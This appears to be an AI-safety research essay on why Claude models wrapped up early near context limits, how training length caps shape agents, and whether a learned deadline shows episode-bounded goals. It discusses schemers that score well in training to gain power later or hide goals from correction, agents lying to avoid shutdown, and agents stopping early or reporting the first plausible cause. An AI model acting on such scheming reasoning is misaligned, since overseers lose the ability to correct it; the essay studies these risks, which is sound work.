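The behaviour faded in the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's post on long-running applications reports that Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior on its own", so the engineer who wrote the post was able to drop the resets and run each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, stating that the behaviour "was gone" and that the resets had become "dead weight". "Largely removed" is the safer reading, because the two posts appear to describe the same work and the second adds little independent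 confirmation.

It is unclear what changed. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 to respond better to the countdown, or Opus 4.5 may not have received one. The December list in *What's new in Claude 4.5* includes it among the models with context awareness, but the 2026 versions of *Context windows* omit it. If the December list is right, a model can receive the countdown and still work steadily. Otherwise, Opus 4.5 may have worked steadily simply because nothing reminded it of the limit.

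Comparing the two models with the countdown on and off would settle this. Anthropic controls that setting but has published no such comparison.

### What happens when the stated budget changes

In 2026 Anthropic introduced task budgets, which let a developer tell some newer models how many tokens they may use on a whole task. The model sees a running countdown and should use it to pace its work. The budget is advisory, and the model may go over it to avoid interrupting an action. A separate setting enforces a hard limit on each response.

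The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns developers about an accounting mistake that comes close to the cleaner test described above. Suppose a model has spent 30,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget. The developer's program resends the full conversation history and also reports that 70,000 tokens remain. The server counts the history itself, according to a later version of *Task budgets*, so it subtracts the same 30,000 tokens again. The countdown then shows about 40,000 tokens left instead of 70,000.

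According to the warning, the false number makes the model wrap up earlier than its real budget requires. The real budget is unchanged, so the stated number must be affecting when the model stops. The warning concerns models later than Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic gives no measurements with it. Still, the warning shows how a model could be precise but wrong about its remaining room if the count it received was too low.

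According to the same page, when the budget is obviously too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours, the model may refuse the task, attempt only a small part of it, or stop early with a partial result. Neither a reflex to stop at late positions nor the effects of a long context can explain a refusal at the outset, because the model has written almost nothing by then. The model must be comparing the stated budget with an estimate of how much work the task involves.

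These models may have learned this behaviour from training on stated budgets, so it doesn't show what they would do under an unstated limit.

### Claude Fable 5 and other models of 2026

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a model released in June 2026, still describes "context-budget concern". In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise its work and hand it over, or cuts its work short. This happens most often when the developer's software shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens.

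The guide advises developers to avoid showing such counts where possible. If they must show them, it recommends telling the model that it has ample room and should not stop because of context limits. This advice nearly reverses the cooking-show comparison of 2025. The October 2026 version of *Context windows* shows a similar shift. Anthropic's software still adds the automatic countdown for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but not for Sonnet 5.5, the Fable models, or Opus models from 4.7 onwards. Anthropic gives no reason there for the change, and it may have had several.

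The guide's wording allows for the possibility that Fable 5 sometimes hurried without a countdown. Those cases would be the most interesting to anyone looking for an implicit deadline, because the model would have been acting on its own estimate of how long the session had run. But the guide describes the behaviour as rare and doesn't specify when in a session it occurs.

For models with context awareness, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still warned in October 2026 that Claude may try to wrap up as it approaches the context limit. Its suggested prompt tells the agent that the software will compact the conversation automatically, so it can continue indefinitely and has no reason to stop early. It also tells the agent to save its progress before the window refreshes. If the prompt works as intended, that would further support the view that agents stop early because of a belief about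 how much room they have left. But the prompt also directly orders the agent to finish the task, and a model could obey that order without revising its estimate of the remaining room.

The guide recommends considering a fresh context window instead of compaction even for recent models, but for a different reason than with Sonnet 4.5. According to the guide, recent models are very good at recovering a project's state from files, such as progress notes, a list of tests and the history of code changes.

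### Early stops that have nothing to do with the window

Some early stopping has simpler causes. Deep in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes ends its turn by saying what it will do next without doing it, or by asking for permission it does not need. The Anthropic guide reports that replying "continue" is enough to restart it. An agent that had concluded it was out of room would probably need to be told that it had room left, so this looks more like a failure to carry on than a response to a limit.

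Developers can also turn down a model's effort setting, which controls how thoroughly it works. Training material from Anthropic lists wrapping up long work before it is finished as a sign that the setting is too low. Someone who saw only the unfinished work could easily mistake this for context anxiety. Raising the setting without changing the context window should show whether low effort was the cause.

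An agent may also stop because it wrongly thinks it has found the answer. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a promotional article about Cognition's use of Fable 5, says that earlier models investigating faults in running software tended to report the first plausible cause they found and then stop. Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, recalls that earlier agents could work on a task for at most about an hour before losing track of it, whereas Fable 5 once worked for eight hours overnight. The article doesn't mention context anxiety, and greater skill alone could account for much of the improvement, but it does show that a recent model can keep working for hours when asked.

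### Step caps during training

No published experiment appears to connect context anxiety to a cap that Anthropic used in training. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the token or turn limits it used when training Sonnet 4.5, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model with different limits. To learn whether a training cap makes agents stop early, researchers have to train their own agents and vary the cap.

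In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents that carry out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and moving between pages. They varied the limit on the number of steps in a rollout. Agents trained under a short limit learned quickly at first, but their performance later declined. At test time they often ended a task too soon, although they were allowed many more steps than in training. Agents that had a long limit from the start learned more slowly, because it is hard to tell which steps helped when the only reward comes at the end of a long rollout.

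The researchers' method starts with a short limit and raises it as training proceeds. The agent first learns basic skills on tasks it can finish quickly, then has room to explore, go back and change its plan. This worked better than keeping the limit fixed.

The short-limit result is more relevant to implicit deadlines than anything reported about Sonnet 4.5, because the developers set and varied the limit, and the early stopping continued after they relaxed it. This supports the third claim, that a habit learned under a cap can outlast the cap. It is weaker support for the second claim, because an agent with only a habit of brevity would also stop too soon.

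Raising the limit should work against both habits, so we can't tell from its success which one the short limit had taught. The same is true of Skywork's later training stages.

The test with two training caps would suit agents well, because turns are easier to count than tokens. Researchers could train one agent with a limit of 60 turns and another with a limit of 100, then allow both more turns and record when each submits its solutions. If the agents have learned deadlines, their submissions should cluster shortly before turn 60 and turn 100 respectively, on both easy and hard tasks.

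To adapt the filler test described earlier to agents, researchers could begin the session with 20 harmless turns, such as listing files unrelated to the task. An agent with a deadline at turn 60 would then submit after about 40 turns of its own work. The set-up would have to leave out reminders about remaining steps, like those in Tang and colleagues' training software.

The scoring rule should also matter. If the software submits unfinished work when the turns run out, as SWE-Master's eventually did, an agent that has already fixed the fault loses nothing by reaching the limit. It therefore has less reason to learn a deadline than an agent that must submit its own work in time. If agents trained under each rule showed the same cluster before the limit, the pressure to submit in time would probably not be the cause.

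## What it means for a goal to end with the episode

The web agents that Shen and colleagues trained kept ending tasks too soon, even when allowed many more steps than in training. That habit concerns when an agent stops working. Its work can still have effects after it stops, so whether anything that happens afterwards matters to the agent is a separate question.

Suppose a company's web service keeps crashing, and an agent has 60 turns to repair it. The cause is a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory until it fails. The agent can restart the service in five turns, which will keep it running normally for about a day. Finding and fixing the leak takes about 40 turns. When the agent stops, an automatic checker tests the service, which then keeps running without the agent.

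Either repair can pass the checker, and the difference between them appears only the next day. An agent with an episode-bounded goal chooses its actions without regard to anything that happens after the episode, so it has no reason to prefer the lasting repair. If the agent has a beyond-episode goal, some later outcomes also affect which actions it chooses, such as whether customers can use the service next week.

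Carlsmith (2023) drew this distinction in *Scheming AIs* while examining whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He noted that a bounded goal need not mention an episode or a date. A model's only goal might be to give a user an honest answer. The answer is complete before the episode ends, so nothing that happens later affects whether the goal is met. If the repair agent's only goal were to write an accurate report of the fault, that goal would also be bounded.

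### Three limits on one agent

An agent can have limits on how long it acts, how far ahead it plans, and which outcomes it values. The 60-turn cap limits how long it acts. The planning limit is how far into the future the agent works out the consequences of its actions. The limit on values is the point after which outcomes no longer affect its choices.

Three agents with the same 60 turns show how the limits come apart.

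| | Foresees tomorrow's crash | Gives weight to tomorrow | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Fixes the leak |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Restarts the service |
| Agent C | No | Yes | Restarts the service |

Agents B and C do the same thing for different reasons. If the service's logs showed that it crashed every day, Agent C would switch to fixing the leak and Agent B would not.

An agent that can act only briefly can still serve a long-term goal. With only 20 turns, Agent A could not fix the leak, but it could schedule a restart every night and leave a note for the engineers.

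*General agents contain world models* (2025) also separates ability from goals in its mathematical definition of an agent. It describes an agent by how often it fails compared with an optimal agent, and by the depth of the most complex goals for which that failure rate holds. The goal is a separate input, so the same ability could serve many goals.

A token or turn cap directly limits how long an agent can act. It may also shape planning, because an agent that never acts past turn 60 never practices carrying out longer plans. That effect could be small, because the model has already learned from earlier training on text how services tend to fail, and the task may require that knowledge within the episode if the checker simulates a week of traffic. The cap's effect on values is the hardest to establish.

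### Why the difference matters for scheming

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model must understand that it is in training, have a beyond-episode goal, and conclude that scoring well now will bring it power that helps achieve that goal. A model with a bounded goal doesn't meet the second condition. If the repair agent cares about nothing after turn 60, it gains nothing from the trust that good behaviour might earn it next month.

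In one of his examples, at least six months must pass before any AI could take control from people. A model that wants only reward on a shorter episode would have no reason to help prepare such a takeover. It would have a reason to report other AIs' preparations if it could earn more reward by doing so.

Bounded goals are also easier to discover. Suppose training accidentally gave the repair agent a curiosity about customers' private records. If it cared only about satisfying that curiosity during the episode, it would read the records whenever it could, including in a test, because later correction would not affect anything it cared about. An agent that wanted to read as many records as possible over the coming years might leave them alone until it was confident nobody was checking.

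The protection is only partial, because an agent with a bounded goal might still lie to avoid being shut down before it finished. An episode lasting a month would also give it time for a lot of planning. A goal that extends beyond the episode is not dangerous in itself, and the service's owner would like the agent to care about next week. Carlsmith notes that developers already want something similar when they train models to refuse help with a bomb, even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

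Carlsmith's gut estimate is that a model has about a 25% chance of scheming if it pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and has learned long real-world tasks through the standard methods of 2023. He suggests that training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk.

Experiments on scheming often give the agent a long-term goal. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies whether an agent receives an objective beyond its immediate task and whether it gets hints about how to pursue that objective. An agent that schemes after receiving both shows that it is capable of scheming, but only the settings with neither can indicate whether training had already given it a long-term goal.

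### Where the episode ends

Whether a goal ends with the episode depends on when the episode ends, and Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is the unit that developers would naturally call an episode, such as a game of chess, a conversation with a user or a 60-turn repair. The incentivized episode is the period over which the consequences of a model's action can affect the training updates it receives for that action. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens in July, but it can also be much shorter. Carlsmith uses the incentivized episode to define beyond-episode goals.

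For the repair agent, the two episodes end together if the checker runs straight after the last turn and the developers then delete the service. If they instead left the service running for two days before scoring it, the agent would still have only 60 turns, but a restart would earn nothing because the service would have crashed again by then. Training would favour fixing the leak, and the incentivized episode would extend two days beyond the agent's last token. The consequences of the agent's actions can therefore affect its reward after the cap has stopped it, up to the time of scoring.

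Developers can unintentionally lengthen the incentivized episode. If they revise old scores, a model could come to care about what happens to its score long after the task ends.

Scoring by prediction complicates the definition, because a forecast of events beyond the episode can then affect what training rewards. A reviewer might give the restart a low score because she expects the service to crash tomorrow. The update depends on her prediction and not on the crash, so the crash is still outside the episode by Carlsmith's definition. Training nevertheless favours agents that prevent it. Carlsmith acknowledges such cases and keeps the definition.

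### Incentives that cross from one episode to the next

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one episode does not affect the environment of the next, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. This assumption would fail if an agent repaired a service in each episode and the next episode began with the service as the agent had left it. A lasting repair in one episode would then make the next easier, so training might reward the agent for looking ahead even though each episode was scored separately.

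*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests a very simple case of this kind. Each step serves as an episode in which an agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

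Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The learning algorithm counted only the immediate reward, so the researchers expected the agent to defect.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more probable, learned to defect. Q-learning instead estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. But in three of five Q-learning runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored future reward.

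The cause was a correlation between successive choices. An agent that has been cooperating usually starts the next step having just cooperated, which makes the rewards for cooperating look good. If it switches to defecting, it soon starts most steps having just defected, so its rewards fall, and so does its estimate for defecting. The estimates for cooperating and defecting therefore stay close, and the agent can keep returning to cooperation.

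Population-based training also produced cooperation. This method trains many agents in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happen to cooperate begin more of their steps having just cooperated, so they tend to score higher. Selection can then spread their behaviour even if each agent's own updates favour defecting. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

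The researchers then tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection. Moving the agents did not work well in the simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did.

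These agents were far too simple to have goals in any rich sense, so the experiment is about incentives. It shows that a developer can call each step an episode, set the algorithm to ignore future reward, and still get behaviour that gives up immediate reward for later reward.

The result probably carries over only weakly to language models trained with GRPO, which belongs to the same family of methods as REINFORCE. If all the rollouts in a group start from the same service, yesterday's repair makes the start easier for all of them and raises all their rewards, and the trainer removes that benefit when it subtracts the group's average. Developers also add some selection when they keep the best of several training runs, but Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than the updates.

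### The case that bounded goals are unnatural

The goal "the service works" has no end date. To turn it into a bounded goal, an agent would need to represent the end of the episode and become indifferent to the service after that point. Carlsmith makes the same argument about a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and the time limit doesn't imply that it drops this goal when the five minutes are over.

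Training may never require the agent to add a time limit to its goal. Suppose that in every training task, any repair to a service that passes the checker also lasts. An agent that wants the service to work and an agent that wants it to work only until the checker has run would then earn the same reward every time. The updates could favour the bounded goal over the unbounded one only if the two goals earned different rewards on some tasks.

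A length cap counts tokens or turns, while the service runs in hours and days. An agent with an implicit deadline at turn 60 has therefore learned when to finish its work, but not the date after which the service may start failing again. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to complete its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes, and asks how that limit would translate into calendar time. He thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

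The best reply is that a large model may need very few extra parameters to add a concept to its goal. Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a related question, whether training would favour schemers because their goals can be simpler. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, that could serve as goals. Then 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, aiming at a concept of average complexity instead of the simplest one takes at most about 50 extra parameters, in a model that may have a trillion. This estimate doesn't transfer exactly, because adding an end date to a goal is different from picking a concept. But a capable agent already has to represent its task and the moment when it submits its work, and reusing those representations could take few extra parameters.

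Some goals also end with the episode without an added date. "The tests pass when I submit" describes an event that is over by the end of the episode, and for a coding agent it is at least as close to what earns the reward as "the service works". The argument that bounded goals are unnatural is therefore strongest for an agent whose goal is about a lasting state of the world, but it gives little reason to expect that training will produce such a goal.

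### The case that training favours bounded goals

With an automatic checker, the reward depends only on what has happened by the time the checker runs. Concern for anything later cannot raise the reward and may lower it. In Carlsmith's example, the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century. Even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely, the model gets no reward for it, and training makes such letters less likely.

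A cap makes such conflicts common. Suppose a restart passes the checker 95% of the time. Fixing the leak usually takes about 40 turns but sometimes many more, so 20% of those attempts run out of turns and score zero, while the rest pass. Restarts then earn 0.95 on average and lasting repairs 0.80, so the updates make restarts more likely. If the cap were 200 turns, nearly all the lasting repairs might finish, and the restarts' advantage could disappear.

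The best reply to this argument is that the updates change behaviour, which can happen without a change in values. The agent might come to give less weight to tomorrow, but it might also learn to try a restart first, or to avoid repairs that could take more than 40 turns, and still fix the leak whenever it had time. Any of these changes would raise the reward under the cap. The pressure also exists only in tasks where present and later success conflict, and a small loss of reward in those tasks may persist through training if the agent does well elsewhere.

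Developers could create more conflicts on purpose by repeatedly offering the agent a chance to give up reward now for a better outcome later, and penalizing it for accepting. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method for models that do not yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand could choose the restart to protect its goal from correction. It would then pass the test with its beyond-episode goal intact, and training would have rewarded it for hiding that goal.

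The premise that later outcomes earn nothing can also fail. It holds for a checker that tests the service once, but a reviewer who scores repairs by how long she expects them to last is already rewarding concern for next week. Developers have reason to score work this way, since they cannot wait a year to see how each rollout turns out. In Carlsmith's example, a company wants a model to maximize the company's profit over the next year and rewards it for actions that look likely to do so. The model might learn to care about the profit, which is a beyond-episode goal, or only about how its actions look to the reviewer, which may be a bounded one.

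Each argument thus depends on the tasks and the scoring. If lasting repairs always take longer than quick ones and the scoring ignores whether repairs last, training discourages concern for later outcomes. If quick and lasting repairs rarely conflict, or the scoring rewards durability, training discourages that concern only slightly or encourages it. We cannot tell which of these conditions held just from knowing that an agent was trained under a 60-turn cap.

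Both arguments also assume that the agent's goal covers a definite period of time. Carlsmith doubts that real models will have such clearly defined goals, and expects their behaviour to come partly from a messy mix of habits and impulses, as it does in people. Such a model might settle on a beyond-episode goal only later, when it reflects on what it has been pursuing. If none of the repair agent's choices in training depended on next week, there may be no fact yet about whether its goal ends with the episode.

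## Whether a learned deadline is evidence of a bounded goal

Suppose the repair agent has learned to submit its work before turn 60, and still does so when it has 150 turns. Someone might argue as follows:

1. The cap taught the agent a deadline.
2. The deadline is part of what the agent aims at.
3. So the agent's aims stop at the deadline.

Even if the cap did teach a deadline, the claim that the deadline is part of the agent's aims could mean either that the agent aims to finish by turn 60 or that it gives weight only to what has happened by then. An agent that reliably finishes in time may well aim to, but that does not limit what it cares about. A builder whose permit ends on Friday aims to finish by Friday and may still want the house to stand for a century. The conclusion that the agent's goal is bounded follows only if the agent gives no weight to anything after turn 60, which is what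 the argument was supposed to establish.

A deadline could still be evidence for a bounded goal without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

odds after seeing the agent hurry = odds before × (chance of hurrying with a bounded goal) / (chance of hurrying with a beyond-episode goal)

If 90% of agents with bounded goals hurry and 80% of agents with beyond-episode goals do, seeing an agent hurry raises the probability of a bounded goal from 50% to only 53%. The two percentages are probably close, for several reasons.

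### Long-term goals also give a reason to hurry

An agent that wants the service to work next week and an agent that wants only to pass the checker both have a reason to submit by turn 60, because neither gets anything it wants if the software cuts it off before it submits a repair. The first may even hurry more, because a missed submission would mean weeks without a working service. A schemer has a further reason to submit on time, since a low score could lead to updates that change its goals.

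Developers may not be able to tell the two agents apart by lifting the cap. An agent with long-term goals would use the extra turns to fix the memory leak, but an agent that wants to pass the checker would also use them if they made passing more likely. If either agent knows it has 150 turns and still rushes to submit by turn 60, it is serving its own goal badly, so the deadline is more likely to be a habit than part of a plan.

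How an agent spends its last turns is better evidence about its goal than the fact that it hurries. With ten turns left, an agent that cared whether the service still worked next week might schedule a nightly restart and warn the engineers, while one that wanted only to pass the checker would restart the service once and submit.

### A habit of stopping needs no goal

Training can produce a deadline just by making closing phrases more likely at late positions. The model doesn't have to represent the cap, have a goal of avoiding it, or predict that anything will happen at turn 60.

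A defender of the argument could answer that a goal is just a stable pattern of choice. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), a study of training agents not to resist being switched off, uses "preference" in this sense, so that an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first. By that standard, an agent that always stops before turn 60 prefers shorter runs.

A preference about the length of a run is different from a preference about the state of the world afterwards. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they would have no reason to resist an early shutdown. Such an agent could have no preference between a 40-turn run and a 60-turn run, but still choose a 60-turn run that leaves the service working next week over other 60-turn runs.

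Obstacles could help to distinguish a goal from a habit. If the submission command fails at turn 55, an agent that is trying to submit in time will look for another way to do so. An agent that has only learned to produce closing phrases may announce that it has finished and stop. Looking for another way would show only that the agent has a goal of submitting, not why it has that goal.

### Turn 60 is not a date

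An agent's last action can affect the service long after turn 60, for example if it schedules a restart. Models also seem unlikely to turn an unstated limit on turns into a date after which nothing matters, since they can struggle to act even on a deadline in seconds that they have read. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiating with each other adapted well to a limit on the number of turns but poorly to a limit in seconds that the prompt stated only once.

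The episode also usually ends at some other turn, because the agent decides when to submit. It may submit at turn 12 on an easy fault and at turn 58 on a hard one, and the checker runs right after each submission. An agent whose concern ended with the episode would stop caring at turn 12 on the easy fault and at turn 58 on the hard one. The agent might have learned to care only until it submits, which would be a bounded goal, but scoring at submission could teach that goal with or without a cap.

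### Notes for a successor

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early near the end of its context window, but it also saved summaries in files without being asked. The summaries seemed intended for later work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hurrying shows a lack of concern for what follows.

Training may account for the notes too, because notes are useful within a single task. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu and colleagues have a model reason, summarise its reasoning and then continue from the summary. A better summary makes a correct final answer more likely, so an agent whose only goal is that answer has a reason to write a good one.

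Developers also ask for notes directly. An October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommends progress files for long tasks. The example file lists the next fault to investigate and includes a warning not to remove any tests. A model with enough practice at this could write notes out of habit, without caring about whoever reads them.

Unrequested notes are therefore only weak evidence against a bounded goal. They would be stronger evidence if notes had never helped the agent earn reward in training and it still spent scarce turns writing notes that only a later agent could use.

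### The case that caps favour short-sighted aims

A length cap might shape an agent's goals even if the deadline the agent learns is not evidence of what those goals are. A tight cap can favour quick restarts over lasting repairs, and it can also discourage work that helps only in later episodes. For example, an agent with 60 turns might avoid spending 30 of them on tests that would make the next ten faults easier to find.

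Under a length cap, reasoning about the long term leaves fewer tokens for the current task. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a 2026 blog post, compares models that seek reward only on the current episode with models that seek it across episodes. One reason it gives to expect the first kind is that reasoning about later episodes uses tokens without improving the current score. The pressure against such reasoning may be slight. If it pushes an extra 1% of rollouts over the cap, and half of those would otherwise have been correct, the average reward falls by only half a percentage point.

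Discounting adds to the pressure where developers use it, although most training frameworks leave it off. *ProCredit* (2026) describes it as a "length tax" on agents, because every extra turn delays all later rewards, which reduces the credit for the actions before them. At a discount of 0.99 per turn, a reward 5 turns away counts for 95% of its value and a reward 40 turns away for 67%. An agent that can restart the service in 5 turns or fix the leak in 40 would learn to restart the service more readily than to fix the leak.

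The blog post tentatively gives a 55% chance that a near-future model that wants reward for its own sake will seek it only on the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that such a model will seek reward beyond the episode and protect that goal during training, and a 20% chance that it will seek reward beyond the episode but not protect the goal. These estimates rest mainly on other considerations, such as how easily training can change a model's idea of what counts as itself.

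However, training that does not reward long-term concern does not necessarily penalise it. Carlsmith points out that evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion years, yet some people have that concern.

Abilities can also extend past the range of training. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that some agents trained to reach nearby goals also become better at reaching distant ones. Because this result is about abilities, it is at most a loose parallel for what agents care about.

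Any pressure towards short-sighted aims also comes from the cap and the scoring. If developers already know that an agent was trained under a 60-turn cap with immediate scoring, seeing it hurry at turn 55 adds little. The hurrying does suggest that the agent often came close to the cap in training, where long investments would have hurt its score. But an agent that responded to the same cap by being brief throughout would have faced much the same pressure.

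### Four tests

To learn what an agent cares about, researchers have to change its situation and see how it responds. The table gives predictions for an agent that normally submits before turn 60. A stopping reflex here means an implicit deadline with no goal behind it. The bounded goal is to pass the checker, and the beyond-episode goal is for the service to work next week.

| Test | Stopping reflex | Budget belief | Bounded goal | Beyond-episode goal |
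|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the cap is gone | Still stops before turn 60 | Keeps working | Keeps working if that could raise its score | Keeps working if that could make the repair last |
| Offer 40 more turns for a small loss of score | May accept, but still stops before turn 60 | Accepts if it thinks it is short of room | Accepts if the turns should gain more score than they cost | Accepts if the turns should make the repair last |
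| Offer a better result next week for a lower score now | No prediction | No prediction | Declines | Accepts, unless it is hiding its goal |
| Ask the agent to hand over its work | Writes notes if it learned to, but still stops before turn 60 | Starts the notes when it thinks room is running out | Writes only as much as the scoring rewards | Includes whatever the successor needs |

An agent that believes it has a limited budget can have either a bounded goal or one that extends beyond the episode. Telling the agent that the cap is gone, or letting it give something up for an extension, can reveal a reflex or a mistaken belief, but does little to show which kind of goal it has. The trade and handover tests can distinguish the two goals.

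Anthropic's suggested prompts for Claude come close to telling an agent that the cap is gone, but they also order it not to stop early. The negotiation experiments show that such cues can have a strong effect, since a reminder at every turn to act with urgency affected behaviour more than a countdown in seconds, even though the reminder gave no information about the time left. In a proper test, the agent would be told only that it has 150 turns.

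The closest experiment to offering a model more time in exchange for a lower score is in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The researchers gave 500 written scenarios to two models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each scenario, the model could leave the chance of an early shutdown as it was or make a longer run more likely. The second option lowered the score for every possible run length but raised the expected score overall.

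Here is how both can be true, with invented numbers. Suppose a short run scores 10 and a long run scores 20, and each has a 50% chance, so the expected score is 15. Giving up one point from either score raises the chance of the long run to 90%. The expected score is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19, or 18.

Qwen gave the paid option an average probability of 0.62, and Llama gave it 0.42. The researchers then trained both models with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing the same run length, which teaches it to vary its choice. This training included no scenarios with payment, but the probability of paying fell to 0.30 for Qwen and 0.23 for Llama. In a control experiment, the trained Qwen still favoured a longer run when the option raised the score at every length. Llama had become reluctant even then, so its reluctance was less selective than Qwen's.

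These results provide little evidence of concern for what happens after a run, because a model that only maximized expected score would make the trade every time. They do show that further training can change how much a model will give up to keep running. The study did not vary the length caps used in the models' original training, and a single written choice would not reveal a reflex that appears only late in a long run. To test for a learned deadline, researchers would have to let the agent trade for real turns in the middle of a task, then record whether it used them.

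The cooperation game of Krueger and colleagues is a template for tests that trade score now against a better result later. The forum post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes applying it to language models. Carlsmith describes a version in which each day's agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that cares only about its own day's reward should take the point.

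Experiments on patience often deliver all rewards within the episode. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), an agent gets 1 point for eating a marshmallow early, or 2 points if it waits until the end of a run, which lasts 20 steps by default. An agent with a bounded goal should wait, because the larger reward also arrives within the run. The experiment would test for a goal that extends beyond the episode if the 2 points went to a later agent after the first agent's score was final.

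Other researchers have asked models to choose between sums of money paid at different dates. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested discounted future payments three to eight times less steeply than people do. Patience about hypothetical money may be unrelated to what a model pursues when it works on a task.

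They also tested whether models could take a stated deadline into account. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. The leading commercial models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. A model that fails this test could also fail to give up score for a later result because it did not follow the timing, whatever its goals. Researchers would have to rule that out before treating the failure as evidence of a bounded goal.

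The wording of the question also matters. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that prompts emphasising the future could move reasoning models towards later rewards. A trade test would therefore need several wordings, none of which hints at the right attitude to time.

Accepting the trade would be more informative than declining it. If an agent gives up score for a later result without being told to, it probably places some weight on that result. If it keeps its score, it may have a bounded goal, or it may have recognised the test and be protecting a long-term goal from correction.

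No published experiment appears to test for bounded goals using handovers, the notes an agent leaves for a fresh agent that takes over its task. A good handover on request shows little about an agent's goals, since developers train models to follow instructions. Researchers could instead request handovers in two versions of the same task, telling the agent in each whether its successor's result will count towards its own score. If the notes helped the successor much less when the successor's result did not count, that would suggest a bounded goal.

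### Carlsmith's proposed experiments

The four tests examine a finished agent, but Carlsmith also wants researchers to study how training produces the time span of a model's goals. They would first identify the incentivized episode for each kind of training by analysing the updates and running tests like the cooperation game. He suggests that developers might make this analysis a standard part of every training process.

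Next, researchers would train models on episodes of different lengths and see how far ahead the models' goals extend. They might test whether a model will give up some gold coins now to get more after a delay longer than any episode it has seen. Carlsmith recommends doing this with models that do not yet understand that they are in training, because those models have no reason to disguise their goals. The models would also need to be goal-directed enough, and understand time well enough, to make this trade-off. Few models may meet both conditions, since a model that can reason about such trades may already know a good deal about how developers train models.

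He is also interested in how a model's sense of time carries over from one environment to another, which bears directly on length caps. An agent that learned to finish a simulated task within 60 turns might treat the limit as 60 turns, as an hour, or as irrelevant when it starts work in a real company.

To apply the proposal to caps, researchers would have to vary the cap separately from the date of scoring. They could train four repair agents, one for each combination of cap (60 or 150 turns) and scoring date (immediately or two days after submission). They would then offer each agent a lower score in return for a service that still works in a month. If caps shape goals, the agents with the 60-turn cap should decline the offer more often, regardless of when they were scored. If the scoring date matters instead, the agents scored immediately should decline more often under either cap. The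 training tasks would need to leave time for a lasting repair within 60 turns, or the shorter cap would favour quick repairs because only they fit.

Recording when each agent stops would connect this experiment to learned deadlines. If agents that hurried before turn 60 were no more likely to decline the trade than agents that had become brief throughout, the deadline would not be evidence about their goals.

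Carlsmith also wants researchers to check whether training against beyond-episode goals still works in situations the training did not cover. For models that may already be scheming, he proposes "honest tests", which try to reveal a model's goals without deceiving it. For example, researchers might credibly offer a model freedom and ample resources inside a secure environment, so that pursuing its real goals there looks better than waiting. According to the 2026 blog post, such tests should expose models that seek reward only on the current episode, because those models lose nothing they care about if developers then decide not to use them.

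### What follows for safety

An agent's habit of finishing early is weak evidence that its goals are short-term, because a schemer that wants a good score also has to submit on time. If a developer treated early finishing as a sign of short-term goals, a schemer that had adapted well to the cap would look safer than an honest agent that sometimes ran out of turns. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and treat a request for more turns as a sign of long-term goals, when the agent may only want a better score on the current task.

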